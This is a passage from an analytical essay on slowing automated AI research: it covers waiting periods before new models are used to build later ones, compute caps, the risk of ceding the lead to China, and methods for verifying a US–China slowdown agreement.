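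The estimate counts only the time gained. If better security prevented a rival from stealing the finished model, the delay would be worth far more than three days. But outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage of its normal cycle.

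Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei said the wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). He wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Lifland modelled both the 14-day wait and the longer one.

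| Measure | Delay before AI can do all AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These delays are much shorter than the combined waiting periods for many model generations, because the company can keep working with its previous model while it waits. A rule that stopped all research during the wait would slow the takeoff much more. But even a wait that allows research has a greater effect as progress speeds up. At Agent-4's pace, a 14-day wait would leave a company's AI researchers two years of algorithmic progress behind its newest model.

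### Limits on automated research

The AI Futures Project prefers a cap on the computing power that companies may use for AI research, which would lower C in the growth model. Suppose that, from the day AI took over the research, a government limited it to a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have used. With λ at 0.5, progress would become ten times faster after about 12 years instead of 3.7. With λ at 1, it would take about 19 years instead of 1.9.

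A fixed cap would not stop progress from accelerating. With r at 1.39, the government would have to cut the permitted compute by about 18% each time software quality doubled just to keep the pace constant. It would also have to set the cap as an amount of compute, because a limit on the share of a company's chips would allow more research whenever the company bought more chips.

Governments could instead block models that become too capable before safety work catches up. Lifland thinks officials should have this power but expects arguments over individual models, because nobody can yet measure their risks reliably. A cap on compute is easier to define, but a government could misuse either power. Chan and colleagues warn that badly designed rules might let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

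### Would slowing down hand the lead to a rival?

A country or company that slows down alone may fall behind. Anthropic has said that if only one laboratory paused, "it would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion Anthropic wants (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. He thinks American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because otherwise Chinese projects could pull ahead and perhaps dominate democracies militarily (Bauschard, 2026, *The Race to What?*).

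One reply is that the lead is long enough to allow some delay. Amodei puts it at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of that length. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. For example, Amodei supports further chip controls, which could lengthen the lead.

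Bauschard, like Fearon, doubts that better AI would bring military dominance, and adds that a lead may disappear when the next model comes out. He also warns that a very large American lead could provoke a preventive attack by China, so a policy of first building a lead and then using the time it gives for safety work might backfire.

Lifland and colleagues write that racing may not protect America's lead over China. If an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, they expect China to be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Slowing down until security improves could then preserve more of the lead than racing would.

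These replies justify a short delay better than a long one. Amodei rejects a complete pause, but he thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. By his figures, America's lead is usually shorter than that. The United States would therefore have to lengthen its lead, accept losing it or persuade China to slow down too. Lifland thinks safety will take many more years than that, which makes an agreement with China even more important.

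In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a verified slowdown by the United States and China. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, said development would then take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year" (Axios' *First look*, 2026). Lifland wants American companies to pause first, to gain time and to show China that the offer is serious. If China still insisted on racing, he would have them resume as slowly as they could without losing, while trying to slow China down. The weak point is that the United States would give up part of its lead before it knew whether China would agree.

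### Verifying an agreement

Each country would need to know that the other was keeping to the limits. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing verification tools before an agreement exists and cite two detailed 2025 studies on verification. No single method would be enough, because each leaves a different way to cheat.

| Method | What it could show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Where large data centres are | What the chips inside them are doing |
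| Chip registers and site inspections | How many chips each country has | Chips made or bought in secret |
| Monitoring devices on chips, with spot checks of recorded work | Whether a site is training a model | Research that looks like ordinary use by customers |
| Evaluators inside companies | Which models do research and how fast they improve | Projects at sites the evaluators cannot enter |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Hidden projects | Projects with few staff, or with AI doing most of the work |

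Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter only because governments can impose serious penalties. The objection is even stronger for an agreement between countries, since no authority stands above the United States and China. If an evaluator found that one of them was cheating, the other could do little except threaten to start racing again.

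The two governments have started with a much smaller measure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) welcomes American steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help prevent misunderstandings, but it would not show whether either side was secretly automating its research. The leaders' November summit set no limits on automated research.

Small-scale cheating would achieve little at the start of a takeoff. A country that hid 5% of its chips could do research at about 22% of its full speed if λ is 0.5, or 5% if λ is 1. But once software had become 100 times more efficient, the hidden chips could do five times as much AI work as all the country's chips did at the start, so inspectors would have to find nearly every chip. Rivals could therefore verify an agreement much more easily before AI takes over the research than during a takeoff.
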